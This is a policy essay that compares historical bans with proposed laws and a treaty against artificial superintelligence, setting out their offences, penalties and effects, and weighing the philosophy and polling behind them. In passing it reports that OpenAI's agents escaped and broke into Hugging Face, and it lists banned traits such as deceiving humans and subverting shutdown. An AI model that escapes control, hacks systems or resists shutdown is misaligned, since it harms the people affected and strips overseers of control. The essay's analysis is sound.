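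Congress did not order a full review of the internment until 1980. *Personal Justice Denied*, the report of the Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians, draws on 20 days of hearings with more than 750 witnesses and on extensive archival research. In a statement held by Densho, an archive of Japanese American history, the commission concluded that the causes were "race prejudice, war hysteria, and a failure of political leadership". A study for the commission estimated the lost income and property at between $810 million and $2 billion in 1983 dollars. The commission recommended a national apology, and in 1988 Congress apologised and granted each survivor $20,000.

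If the commission was right, national security was only part of the purpose, and it helped hide an old prejudice. Anyone trying to establish a ban's purpose therefore has to look beyond the reasons lawmakers gave for it.

### Export controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended recipients can read them. American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages, so the government restricted the export of encryption software. It put encryption on its list of munitions, "alongside bombs and flamethrowers", in the words of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group (quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Bernstein v. United States*). Exporters needed permission from the State Department.

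Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle and sued so that he could publish it, both in a scientific paper and as computer code. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy But Not Gone* (1999) explains that courts almost never reviewed decisions about export licences, so a constitutional claim was about the only way to challenge one.

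In May 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges ruled two to one for Bernstein. According to Barnes Richardson's *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Finds That the Export Administration Regulations* (2003), they held that the rules unlawfully restrained speech before publication. They objected that officials had unlimited discretion and that applicants had no guarantee of a prompt decision or court review, according to LexPlug's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. These faults would have been serious even if strong encryption had been as dangerous as the government believed.

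The ruling never became a lasting precedent. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, and that the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing could take place. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict, but the case ended in 2003 with the constitutional question unresolved.

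It is hard to measure what the controls achieved, because the agencies keep secret what they read. For years American companies sold foreign customers software with deliberately weak encryption, which presumably helped the agencies read their messages. But programmers abroad could write strong encryption of their own, and it was legal to export code printed in a book even when exporting the same code on a disk was not. Many browsers and websites also still supported the weak encryption after the rules ended. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick them into using it, which put people at risk, including Americans, because it was by then easy to break.

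Unlike the officials who ran the internment, policymakers checked their assumptions while the ban was in force. Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study encryption policy. In 1996 its experts recommended loosening the controls, and the government loosened them substantially in 2000.

### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He called this "the greatest possible danger and hazard". In 1968 governments agreed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons for the time being, provided they negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promise never to acquire any and to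 let inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, they may develop civilian nuclear power.

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Of those, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Nine is far fewer than Kennedy warned of, but his forecast is a poor measure of what would have happened without the treaty, because he was arguing for a nuclear test ban and describing what might follow if negotiators failed. Many governments never wanted the bomb, and others relied on American protection. Still, the treaty probably deserves some of the credit, because a government can give up nuclear weapons more comfortably if inspectors are checking that its neighbours have done the same.

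The treaty binds states and sends nobody to prison. Governments have responded to suspected cheating with sanctions and occasionally with air strikes.

Critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty object mainly that it is unequal. Indian officials have called it nuclear apartheid, because it accepts nuclear weapons in five countries and forbids them everywhere else. Its defenders can reply that states without nuclear weapons chose to join and are safer if fewer countries have them. They can also say that the inequality was meant to be temporary, though that is becoming harder to believe. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that military stockpiles held about 9,745 warheads in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. Russia and the United States own about 83% of them, and the last treaty limiting their long-range weapons expired in February. In May, the third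 Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in a row ended without an agreed document. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, called this a blow to the "grand bargain" on which the treaty rests and expected the treaty's legitimacy to suffer further.

### Why some bans went worse than others

| Ban | Who wanted the banned thing | How visible violations were | What happened to penalties | Who bore most of the burden | When officials reviewed the premise |
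|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | Millions of drinkers | Often hidden | Rose sharply in 1929 | Poorer drinkers and small sellers | After about ten years |
| Crack | Users and dealers | Often hidden, but easier to see on the street | Rose in 1988, fell in 2010 | Low-level dealers, mostly Black | From 1995, but Congress resisted |
| Internment | People who wanted to stay at home | Very visible | No significant change | Japanese Americans | From 1980 |
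| Encryption | Software companies, researchers and their users | Hard to see, since copying is easy | No significant change | Programmers, exporters and foreign users | In the 1990s, while the ban was in force |
| Nuclear weapons | A few governments | Fairly visible to inspectors and satellites | Sanctions grew against particular states | States without the weapons | At conferences every five years |

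Prohibition was hard to enforce because millions of people wanted to drink, saw nothing wrong with it and could do it in private. The Wickersham Commission thought a free country can enforce a law only as far as normally law-abiding people agree with it. When police cannot catch most offenders, they catch the ones who are easiest to find, often poor people. Nuclear inspectors have a much easier job, because few governments want a bomb badly enough to build one and the work requires large facilities and unusual materials.

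A ban can be easy to enforce and still be unjust. The internment of Japanese Americans was the worst of these bans and probably the easiest to enforce, because the army had little trouble finding people and few of them resisted. Widespread disobedience of Prohibition at least forced Congress to reconsider it.

Congress raised the penalties for alcohol offenses when people broke the law, and added to its penalties for crack within two years. Legislators are tempted to lengthen maximum sentences because at first this takes little more than a vote, whereas catching more offenders takes police, prosecutors and courts. But under Prohibition the courts already had more cases than they could handle, so the tougher law mostly made punishment more arbitrary.

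Reviews helped only when somebody acted on them. The government loosened the encryption rules four years after the National Research Council's advice, but Congress took 15 years to act on the Sentencing Commission's advice about crack. Survivors of the camps waited more than four decades for an apology. Software companies had money and lobbyists, and drinkers had votes, but people in prison for selling crack had little influence. These cases are too few and too different to establish a rule, but they suggest that a review is not much use unless the people who bear the burden can make legislators pay attention to it.

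### What a ban on AI would share with each

A ban on superintelligence would share some advantages of nuclear controls, because few organisations can train the most advanced AI systems, and training them requires large data centres that are hard to hide. The ban could also be unfair in the same way, if countries with leading laboratories kept the systems they had already built and told everyone else to stop.

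Once developers have trained a system, though, AI is more like encryption, because the system is a file that people can copy and its methods can spread in papers and conversations. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so violations that are visible today may become hard to detect. Bernstein's case is relevant too, because a ban that reached published research or code could restrict speech as well as dangerous projects.

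Few people want superintelligence the way people in 1925 wanted alcohol, but a great many want more capable AI, and companies can make fortunes by supplying it. If a ban also covered much of the work of developing more capable AI, it would face something like the demand that defeated Prohibition, and legislators would be tempted to respond with longer prison sentences.

The crack law shows the risk of using a number to stand in for danger. Prosecutors need something they can prove in court, such as a weight of cocaine or an amount of compute, but if legislators choose the number badly, minor offenders can be punished while more dangerous ones go free. Supporters of a ban on AI have also seized on a vivid event, the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. The facts of that episode are much firmer than the early reports about Len Bias, but they do not establish where legislators should set the limit.

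Unlike the internment, an AI ban would punish people for what they do. Its defenders could still reason as DeWitt did, if they treated every quiet year as proof that the ban was working and every incident as proof that it should be stricter. Researchers could also come under suspicion because of where they were born. In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to combat Chinese economic espionage, and its investigators pursued a number of academics of Chinese descent. The department ended the programme in 2022 after complaints of bias.

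The AI companies that would lose most from a ban are rich and well connected, so legislators would probably hear their complaints at least as quickly as they heard those of software exporters. Nobody could organise the patients who would have lived if a more capable system had found a cure, because nobody would know who they were. The people a ban saved from a catastrophe would be just as hard to identify.

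## What the proposed AI bans forbid and punish

The details of a ban often determine who goes to prison. Under Prohibition, ordinary beer was illegal because of the Volstead Act's low limit on alcohol, not because of the Eighteenth Amendment itself. The things to look for in an AI ban are therefore how it defines its target, which acts it forbids, what state of mind makes an act a crime, who fills in the details, and what the penalty is.

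For the town's ban on outdoor fires, the council has to decide whether a gas barbecue is a fire, and whether people may carry matches as long as they don't light them. A farmer whose tractor throws a spark into dry grass may be blameless, or reckless if the farmer knew the exhaust was faulty. If the fire chief can declare any day "dry", the chief decides much of what the law forbids. People can judge the fine only once they know all this, because £500 may be fair for setting a hillside alight but absurd for carrying matches.

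### The British bill

Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped ControlAI draft the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reports that ControlAI published the bill the day before Alex Sobel introduced it. The definition of superintelligence that Pinsent Masons quotes from the bill as introduced matches ControlAI's May draft, except that "capabilities" has become "capability". The section numbers and finer details below come from the May draft, and Sobel's version may differ on some of them.

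Section 3 of the draft defines superintelligence by the harm a system can do, not by how clever it is. An AI system qualifies if it can cause "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition would exclude an AI that outdid every living mathematician but posed no threat to these bodies, and it might include a much narrower system that could cripple the police.

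Nobody can run that test on a system that does not exist yet, so the draft also regulates precursors, which it divides into resources, skills and "accelerants". The draft only monitors resources, which are inputs such as compute. The Home Secretary can register major suppliers, which must then record who gets their compute, how much and, if they know, what it is for. Any supplier that suspects a customer of using compute for an offence must report it.

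Skills are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. Section 5 requires the Home Secretary to list four of them: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into seriously harmful acts, acquiring money to pay for infrastructure or staff, and developing dangerous technology such as chemical weapons. An ability counts only if the system can use it "independently", with no person meaningfully directing the important steps.

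An accelerant is a research aim that would make superintelligence significantly more likely if achieved. Section 6 names only one, automated AI research and development, in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work with "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it chooses or strongly influences the aims or methods of the research without a person approving them before each material stage. A laboratory could therefore stay within the law by having its staff approve every stage, though the draft does not define a stage.

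The Home Secretary could add to all three lists. Parliament would have to vote for any new skill or accelerant, but an addition to the resources list would become law unless Parliament objected.

The main offence, in section 7, is intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop a superintelligence or to "facilitate" its development. Facilitating includes automated AI research and any activity designed to produce a material improvement in a listed skill. On this wording, a prosecutor could prove the offence by showing that the defendant set out to make a model materially better at breaking into computers on its own, without showing that the defendant wanted a superintelligence.

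Under section 7(3), it is no defence to this charge that the defendant meant to produce benefits "of any kind", followed a voluntary safety code, or did the work as a sideline to other research. It is understandable that ControlAI wanted this rule, since almost any laboratory could tell a jury that it was trying to cure cancer.

People can also commit the offence through recklessness. The prosecution must show a substantial risk that the work could develop or facilitate a superintelligence, and that the defendant ignored that risk or went ahead anyway when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have. But under section 8(2), the court presumes a substantial risk whenever the work is materially connected with a material improvement in a listed skill.

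The draft does not state whether a defendant can rebut this presumption, though a British court would probably allow it. However, section 8(3), which treats a breach of official precautions as evidence of recklessness, expressly allows for "evidence to the contrary", and a prosecutor could argue that section 8(2) omits this phrase deliberately. Courts must take account of extra precautions that a defendant took to prevent superintelligence, but must give no credit for precautions designed to control a superintelligence after it exists.

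An individual who intentionally or recklessly develops, deploys or operates a superintelligence faces up to life in prison, and section 18 extends this maximum to automated AI research. A company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The 10% limit applies to any company with a turnover above £180 million, so one that takes in £50 billion a year could be fined up to £5 billion. If the offence continues, the court can add daily fines of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The court must also confiscate the models, data, code and hardware involved, and normally destroy them.

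Under section 22, junior staff can also be guilty, because anyone who takes part in activities that contribute to a company's offence commits it too. Employees have a defence if they show that they did not intend to take part in anything that might be an offence, could not reasonably have known that they were, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. When sentencing, judges must consider how senior the offender was and what they did to limit the risk. The main prohibitions also bind the Crown, so the government could not continue forbidden work in its own laboratories.

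Lesser offences carry lighter penalties. People who obstruct an inspector or ignore an official order face up to two years in prison, and developers who fail to take required precautions face a fine set by the Home Secretary. The May draft has some drafting errors in these provisions. For example, section 20 applies that fine to an offence under section 13(7), but the offence is in section 13(9).

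Long before any trial, the Home Secretary could intervene in three ways:

- **Inspections (section 25).** Inspectors can enter business premises, but not private homes, without a court warrant. They can copy records and test AI systems, and can forbid the company to watch or record the tests.
- **Suspension notices (section 26).** The Home Secretary can halt an activity on a reasonable belief that somebody has broken the law or is likely to, and that carrying on would risk contributing to a superintelligence. The draft sets no maximum length and creates no right of appeal, although the recipient could still ask a court for judicial review.
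- **Emergency directions (section 29).** These can bind people who have broken no law. If a listed skill is approaching a level that threatens national security, the Home Secretary can order the developer or operator to stop for up to six months. The Home Secretary must first consider less restrictive measures, and must give Parliament reasons for any renewal.

### The American bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493, defines superintelligence in two ways, and a system has to meet only one definition to qualify. The first covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The second covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A system that did most mental work better than people but could never threaten anybody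 would therefore be illegal in the United States, though it might be legal in Britain.

The sponsors seem to have narrowed the bill before introducing it. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks. The definition in the introduced bill requires a system to exceed human cognitive ability (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

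The bill also reaches systems well short of superintelligence. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, according to Reason. They include the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development and to hack into computers. Roll Call names three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, names it as a dangerous ability that the sponsors wanted to ban.

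Reason reports that the American bill bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of these traits, and that using it only inside a company counts as deploying it. The official summary seems gentler on self-modification, which Stan notes it lists as a warning sign to watch for. But Casar described the traits to reporters as grounds for a ban. Because it bans possession, the American bill is much wider than the British draft, under which nobody commits a crime just by having a model with a listed skill.

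The penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. The 20-year maximum applies to individuals. The state would dissolve companies that violate the ban, a penalty the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar compare these penalties to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Besides the permanent bans, the bill would immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, which the official summary defines as systems trained on 10^25 or more operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twice that figure, so the pause would cover all of today's leading models. It would end only once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set its rules, so a Congress that disliked AI could prolong it by refusing to fund the staff.

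After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit a plan before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public. A board of experts would give the department scientific advice, but department officials would decide what most developers could do from day to day. They would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from existing systems and the destruction of any superintelligence.

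### The draft treaty

National bans don't stop development in other countries, so the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's argument that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. MIRI's researchers accept that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI nearer 10%, but they think governments would still have to respond to that risk.

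The treaty relies mainly on limits on compute, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge what a system might become. It would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations and accept monitoring. For *post-training*, which is further training to improve particular abilities of a finished model, the limit would be 10^23 operations per run. Owners would have to keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a common AI chip, in a monitored facility.

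States would also have to forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. They could act against countries that refused, using force as a last resort. People could keep using existing AI systems. A treaty binds states, so each government would need to pass its own criminal law before it could imprison anyone for breaking these limits.

### The data center moratorium

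Sanders had already tried a different approach in March, with a bill to stop AI data center construction. In his office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, the sponsors call it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity".

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S. 4214, would ban building or upgrading two kinds of facility. The first is any facility used to develop or operate AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill leaves undefined. The second is any facility with a power capacity above 20 megawatts, roughly what 16,000 American homes use, that also has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers.

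The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met many conditions and expressly ended it. Under those laws, the federal government would have to approve AI products before their release. Workers would have to share in the gains from AI, and government policies would have to prevent AI from displacing them. New data centers could not raise anybody's electricity bill, harm the environment or take subsidies. They would also have to create union jobs and give local communities a veto.

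Many of these conditions have little to do with human survival. The bill would still forbid building a data center that posed no danger of catastrophe if the center raised electricity prices, while companies could keep training increasingly capable models in their existing data centers. The bill makes more sense as a way to gain bargaining power over the whole industry than as a ban on dangerous systems.

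The moratorium contains no criminal penalties. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The Commerce Department would have to block exports of chips for AI data centers, or for training AI at scale, to countries without comparable laws. People who break American export controls can already go to prison, so those who violate the chip export ban might still be imprisoned.

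### Three people under the four texts

These texts might affect the work of three hypothetical people. The first runs a frontier laboratory with offices in London and San Francisco. The second is a security researcher who trains a model to find flaws in widely used software so that its makers can fix them. The third is a hobbyist who runs an *open-weight* model at home, meaning one whose developer has published its trained parameters for anyone to download.

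| | British draft | S. 5493 | MIRI's treaty | S. 4214 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of a frontier lab | Probably an offence, unless staff approve each stage of AI-run research | Probably an offence, even to keep current models | Must stop large training runs | May not build or upgrade data centers, but may keep training |
| Security researcher | Probably an offence if the model can break in by itself | Probably an offence | Mostly free to continue | No direct effect |
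| Hobbyist | Usually legal | Possibly an offence | Free to continue | No direct effect |

The head of the laboratory has the most obvious problem, because laboratories like this one already use AI to build AI. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that by August 2026, AI systems were completing 26% of Anthropic's internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Under the British draft, much depends on how closely people direct that work. The *Technical primer* published in November by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. That would help the defence, but the draft requires approval before *every* material stage, and "high-level supervision" suggests that the agents often choose their methods without it.

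The lab head could order staff to approve each stage, or move the work to San Francisco, since the British offences apply only if a substantial part of the work takes place in the UK. The company might still commit the main offence in London by making its models much better at a listed skill, even as a side effect of general improvements. The court would then presume a substantial risk, and the outcome would depend on whether the judge or jury thought the company had behaved reasonably.

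Moving to San Francisco would make the lab head's position worse if S. 5493 became law. Human approval would not help there, because the bill bans systems for what they are *able* to do. Reason points out that the sponsors have said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, and Cotra (2026) thinks the company has already crossed it, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A company in that position could hardly claim that its models do not "greatly accelerate" AI research. On this reading, the lab head could be breaking the law just by leaving the current models on the company's servers.

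The security researcher's work stays within the limits on compute. Suppose the researcher takes an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, already trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and trains it on another billion tokens about software flaws. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the original training took about 6 × 10^24 operations and the researcher's addition takes about 4 × 10^20. The total is below the threshold for the American pause, and the researcher's own run is about 240 times smaller than the largest post-training run the treaty allows.

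Rules about abilities are much more dangerous for the researcher, because finding a flaw in order to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one in order to break in. In Britain the researcher could face the main charge in section 7, which carries a maximum sentence of life in prison, and could not use the work's benefits as a defence. The researcher's best argument would be that the draft counts only the ability to break in *independently*, which a model arguably lacks if it points out suspicious code and leaves the rest to a person. But defenders would often prefer a model that confirms a flaw by exploiting it on a test copy of the software, because it wastes less of their time on false alarms. That model is much more likely to count as able to break in independently.

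Under S. 5493, the researcher would also be developing and possessing a system that can hack into computers. No published account of the bill mentions an exception for defensive work. The researcher might persuade a jury that the project was neither an intentional nor a reckless violation, but would find it difficult to deny knowing that the model could hack into computers after training it to do so.

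The hobbyist would be fairly safe under the British draft. Running a model does not count as developing one, and the draft makes running a model an offence only if the model is a superintelligence. Inspectors could not enter the hobbyist's home, but the Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction to stop using a model that had become a threat to national security.

It would be different if the hobbyist left an AI agent running overnight to redesign and retrain a small model. The agent would be doing AI research without anyone approving each stage, and section 14 has no minimum size. The hobbyist could in theory face the same maximum sentence as the head of the laboratory. A prosecutor would be unlikely to bring a case, but the wording of the law would allow it.

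In the United States, the hobbyist would risk prosecution for possessing a banned system. Many chatbots can lie convincingly, and if that counts as the trait of deceiving humans, the hobbyist has a banned system on a home computer. Prosecutors would still have to prove intent or recklessness, and they might struggle to show that a person who downloaded a popular model had knowingly done something dangerous. Proving it would be easier if the government had announced that such models were illegal and the hobbyist had kept one anyway.

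## Who has the right to impose a ban

The head of a frontier laboratory knows far more about AI than almost any member of Congress or Parliament. If legislators forbid the laboratory's work, its head may well ask what gives them the right. They can reply that they followed the correct lawmaking procedure, but that shows only that the ban is legally valid.

### Why a researcher should obey

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that authority has to be useful to the people who obey it. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that a rule normally binds people if following it helps them act on their existing reasons better than their own judgement would. A hiker who wants to stay alive should obey a ranger's order to leave a slope, because the ranger knows more about avalanches. As Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, the hiker doesn't need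 to understand the ranger's reasoning but does need some way to check the ranger's record.

Everyone has a strong reason not to help cause a catastrophe, so if superintelligence is as dangerous as some people fear, a ban could help researchers act on that reason. But Raz accepted that a government may have authority over some people and not others. He thought an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to its authority on the safety of drugs. By the same logic, a ban on superintelligence might bind most people but not the leading AI researchers, who are the only people able to break it.

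Raz's account can avoid this odd result in two ways. Experts may be worse judges than they think, particularly if their salaries and shares depend on the answer. They may also need a law to coordinate them. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, Lord Hunt told the House of Lords in January that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same. A developer in that position has a reason to slow down but cannot act on it alone, because a rival would take the lead. A law that stopped every developer at once would help, even if the legislators knew little about AI.

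John Rawls cared more about the reasons lawmakers can give. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that citizens may coerce one another only on terms that all reasonable citizens could accept, whatever their religion or philosophy. He applied this mainly to constitutional questions and basic justice, but a law that imprisons people for research at least comes close to raising such questions. He also wanted citizens to rely on common sense and uncontroversial science when arguing about them.

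The prediction that superintelligence would kill everyone is very controversial, but legislators could justify a ban on the more modest ground that many informed people think a catastrophe is possible and nobody can yet show that they are wrong. Even people who think the danger is remote can accept that. In the Lords debate, the Bishop of Hereford quoted Aquinas and talked about love and wisdom, but he also wanted people to be able to shut machines down safely, a reason an atheist could accept without sharing his theology.

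People will go on disagreeing about justice, as they will about AI. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Jeremy Waldron argued that they often need a common policy anyway, and that majority voting is a respectful way to choose one because it gives everyone's opinion equal weight. Thomas Christiano similarly argued in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that institutions must treat people as equals in a way those people can see for themselves, and that a fair vote does this even when they cannot agree on the right answer. On this view, researchers who defy a democratic ban are claiming that their judgement should count for more than everyone else's.

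Real legislatures are only roughly fair. In 2024 Labour won nearly two thirds of the seats in the Commons with about a third of the vote, and Wyoming has as many senators as California.

### When the experts disagree

Experts disagree about how soon superintelligence might arrive and how dangerous it would be. Lord Tarassenko told the Lords that Geoffrey Hinton thinks it is fairly close, while Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, thinks it is a long way off and that developers will not reach it with language models. The philosophers' accounts of authority can imply different answers when experts disagree in this way.

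Suppose the danger is real, and a minister consults the best scientists available and then bans superintelligence by decree, without asking Parliament. Raz could say that the decree binds most researchers because it keeps them from making a terrible mistake. Waldron and Christiano would object that nobody else had a say. Rawls would also object, because reasonable citizens would be unlikely to accept a constitution that let a minister alone create serious criminal offences.

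Suppose Parliament passes the ban by a few votes after an honest debate, but the danger is imaginary. Waldron and Christiano would still expect researchers to obey the ban while trying to get it repealed. Rawls would probably agree, if MPs had relied on reasons that everyone could weigh. Raz's answer would depend on whether legislators generally judge this kind of risk better than researchers do, and no legislature has a record of judging it.

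If MPs voted for a ban on advanced AI because they believed only God may create minds, Rawls would reject their reason. Waldron would be more willing to accept the result, because he does not think believers must leave their religion out of politics. Raz would mostly ignore the MPs' motives and ask whether the ban helped people do what they ought to do anyway.

Rost also discusses what the philosopher David Estlund calls the "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that knowing more gives people a right to rule. Scientists who fear superintelligence do not gain authority over other researchers merely by being right, nor do developers gain the right to decide what risks everyone else runs just because they understand AI best.

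The democratic accounts are the most useful for judging an AI ban because people can apply them without first settling who is right about the danger. But they rely heavily on the vote being fair, and even a fair vote can produce an unjust law.

### Does the public want a ban?

Supporters of a ban often cite opinion polls, although polls are not votes. One of the most detailed is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute published. The firm asked about superintelligence again a year later, in a survey that Mousicos (2026) describes in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll in which voters had to choose between pairs of policies. Two more polls concerned the pace of development. One is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial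 Intelligence* (2026), and the other is an AP-NORC survey that Labow (2026) summarises in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

| Poll | Sample | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults, online | How should developers proceed with superhuman AI? | 64% said never, or only once they confirm it is safe and controllable; 30% said never |
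| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters, opt-in online panels | A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, or no regulation? | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Same voters | A ban on more powerful systems, or mandatory safety standards? | Standards 66%, ban 21% |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026, in Mousicos | 1,000 registered US voters | Do you support or oppose companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything? | 58% opposed |
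| AP-NORC, September 2026, in Labow | 2,140 US adults, probability-based panel | Is AI developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too quickly 64%, too slowly 8% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | Which of four options is closest to what AI companies should do? | 30% said stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety; 47% said slow down |

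Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when it was mandatory standards. The institute concluded that voters were objecting to the lack of rules more than asking for a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

More people fear superintelligence than support a ban. In an online survey of 8,559 people, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 69% expected AI more intelligent than humans to be mostly harmful. But people who expect harm can still want engineers to work on preventing it. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, from the Future of Life Institute, reports 2025 results in which 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove advanced AI safe, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated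 development. Many respondents must have supported both, even though regulators cannot oversee development that has stopped.

Before asking about superhuman AI, the 2025 survey also described it to respondents and told them it might follow human-level AI within weeks, which may have made them more cautious. The AP-NORC poll has the best sample, but it asked about AI in general.

The public seems to want something closer to a pause than a permanent ban. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. This position is closer to the Statement on Superintelligence than to the permanent part of S. 5493. Only 30% answered "never" in 2025, but that was before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and opinion may have hardened since then. Concern is also growing in Britain, according to YouGov's *Britons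 are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. But none of these results shows public support for imprisoning researchers for up to 20 years.

Americans also have doubts about the people who would write the law. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. In the 2025 survey, people most often wanted international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, with the companies building it in fourth place.

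### What a majority may do to a minority

Suppose a clear majority did want the ban and voted for it. The majority would itself lose some possible benefits, since 67% of people in the 2025 survey thought solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. But AI researchers would lose their work, and some might lose their liberty.

Waldron distinguishes the people who lose a vote from the people whose rights are at stake in it, who may be a different group. In the 2025 survey, 52% of AI and machine learning workers supported unrestricted development, but the policy they supported most was heavily regulated development. The sample of 2,000 adults must have included few of these workers, so the numbers are rough, but AI workers are not a united group whom everyone else has outvoted.

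Christiano worries about minorities that lose one vote after another, because the process stops treating them as equals in any way they could recognise. AI researchers are in a much better position because they can vote, their employers can afford lobbyists, and most could find other well-paid work. Japanese Americans in 1942 had far less protection. Immigrants from Japan could not become citizens, so they could not vote, and most Americans supported removing them from the West Coast.

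Waldron would let legislatures settle even disputes about rights, if the society takes rights seriously. Christiano thinks a majority loses its authority if it takes away other people's votes or basic liberties. On either view, a majority can decide to stop a dangerous technology, and researchers who disagree have good reason to comply. It is much harder to defend a majority that jails people under a rule they could not understand, or exempts its favourite company. Legislators who win a vote have the right to decide, but they still have to justify how they treat the people who lost.

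### The risk that nobody agreed to

Many supporters of a ban think that the people building advanced AI should have to justify themselves, rather than the people who want to stop them. If a factory owner stored explosives beside a school, the owner would have to explain why they were there, and the parents would not have to prove that they had the right to object.

AI developers have themselves described the dangers of their technology. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), brought by four nonprofits, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as putting the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites a November filing in which Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Almost none of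 the people at risk have agreed to it, and they cannot move somewhere safer. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of killing everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Lord Strasburger told the House of Lords that such a risk would be unthinkable in aviation.

A government that does not ban advanced AI is also making a choice, because its courts enforce the laboratories' contracts and its police protect their data centers. It therefore owes the people at risk an explanation for allowing the work, just as it would owe researchers an explanation for forbidding it.

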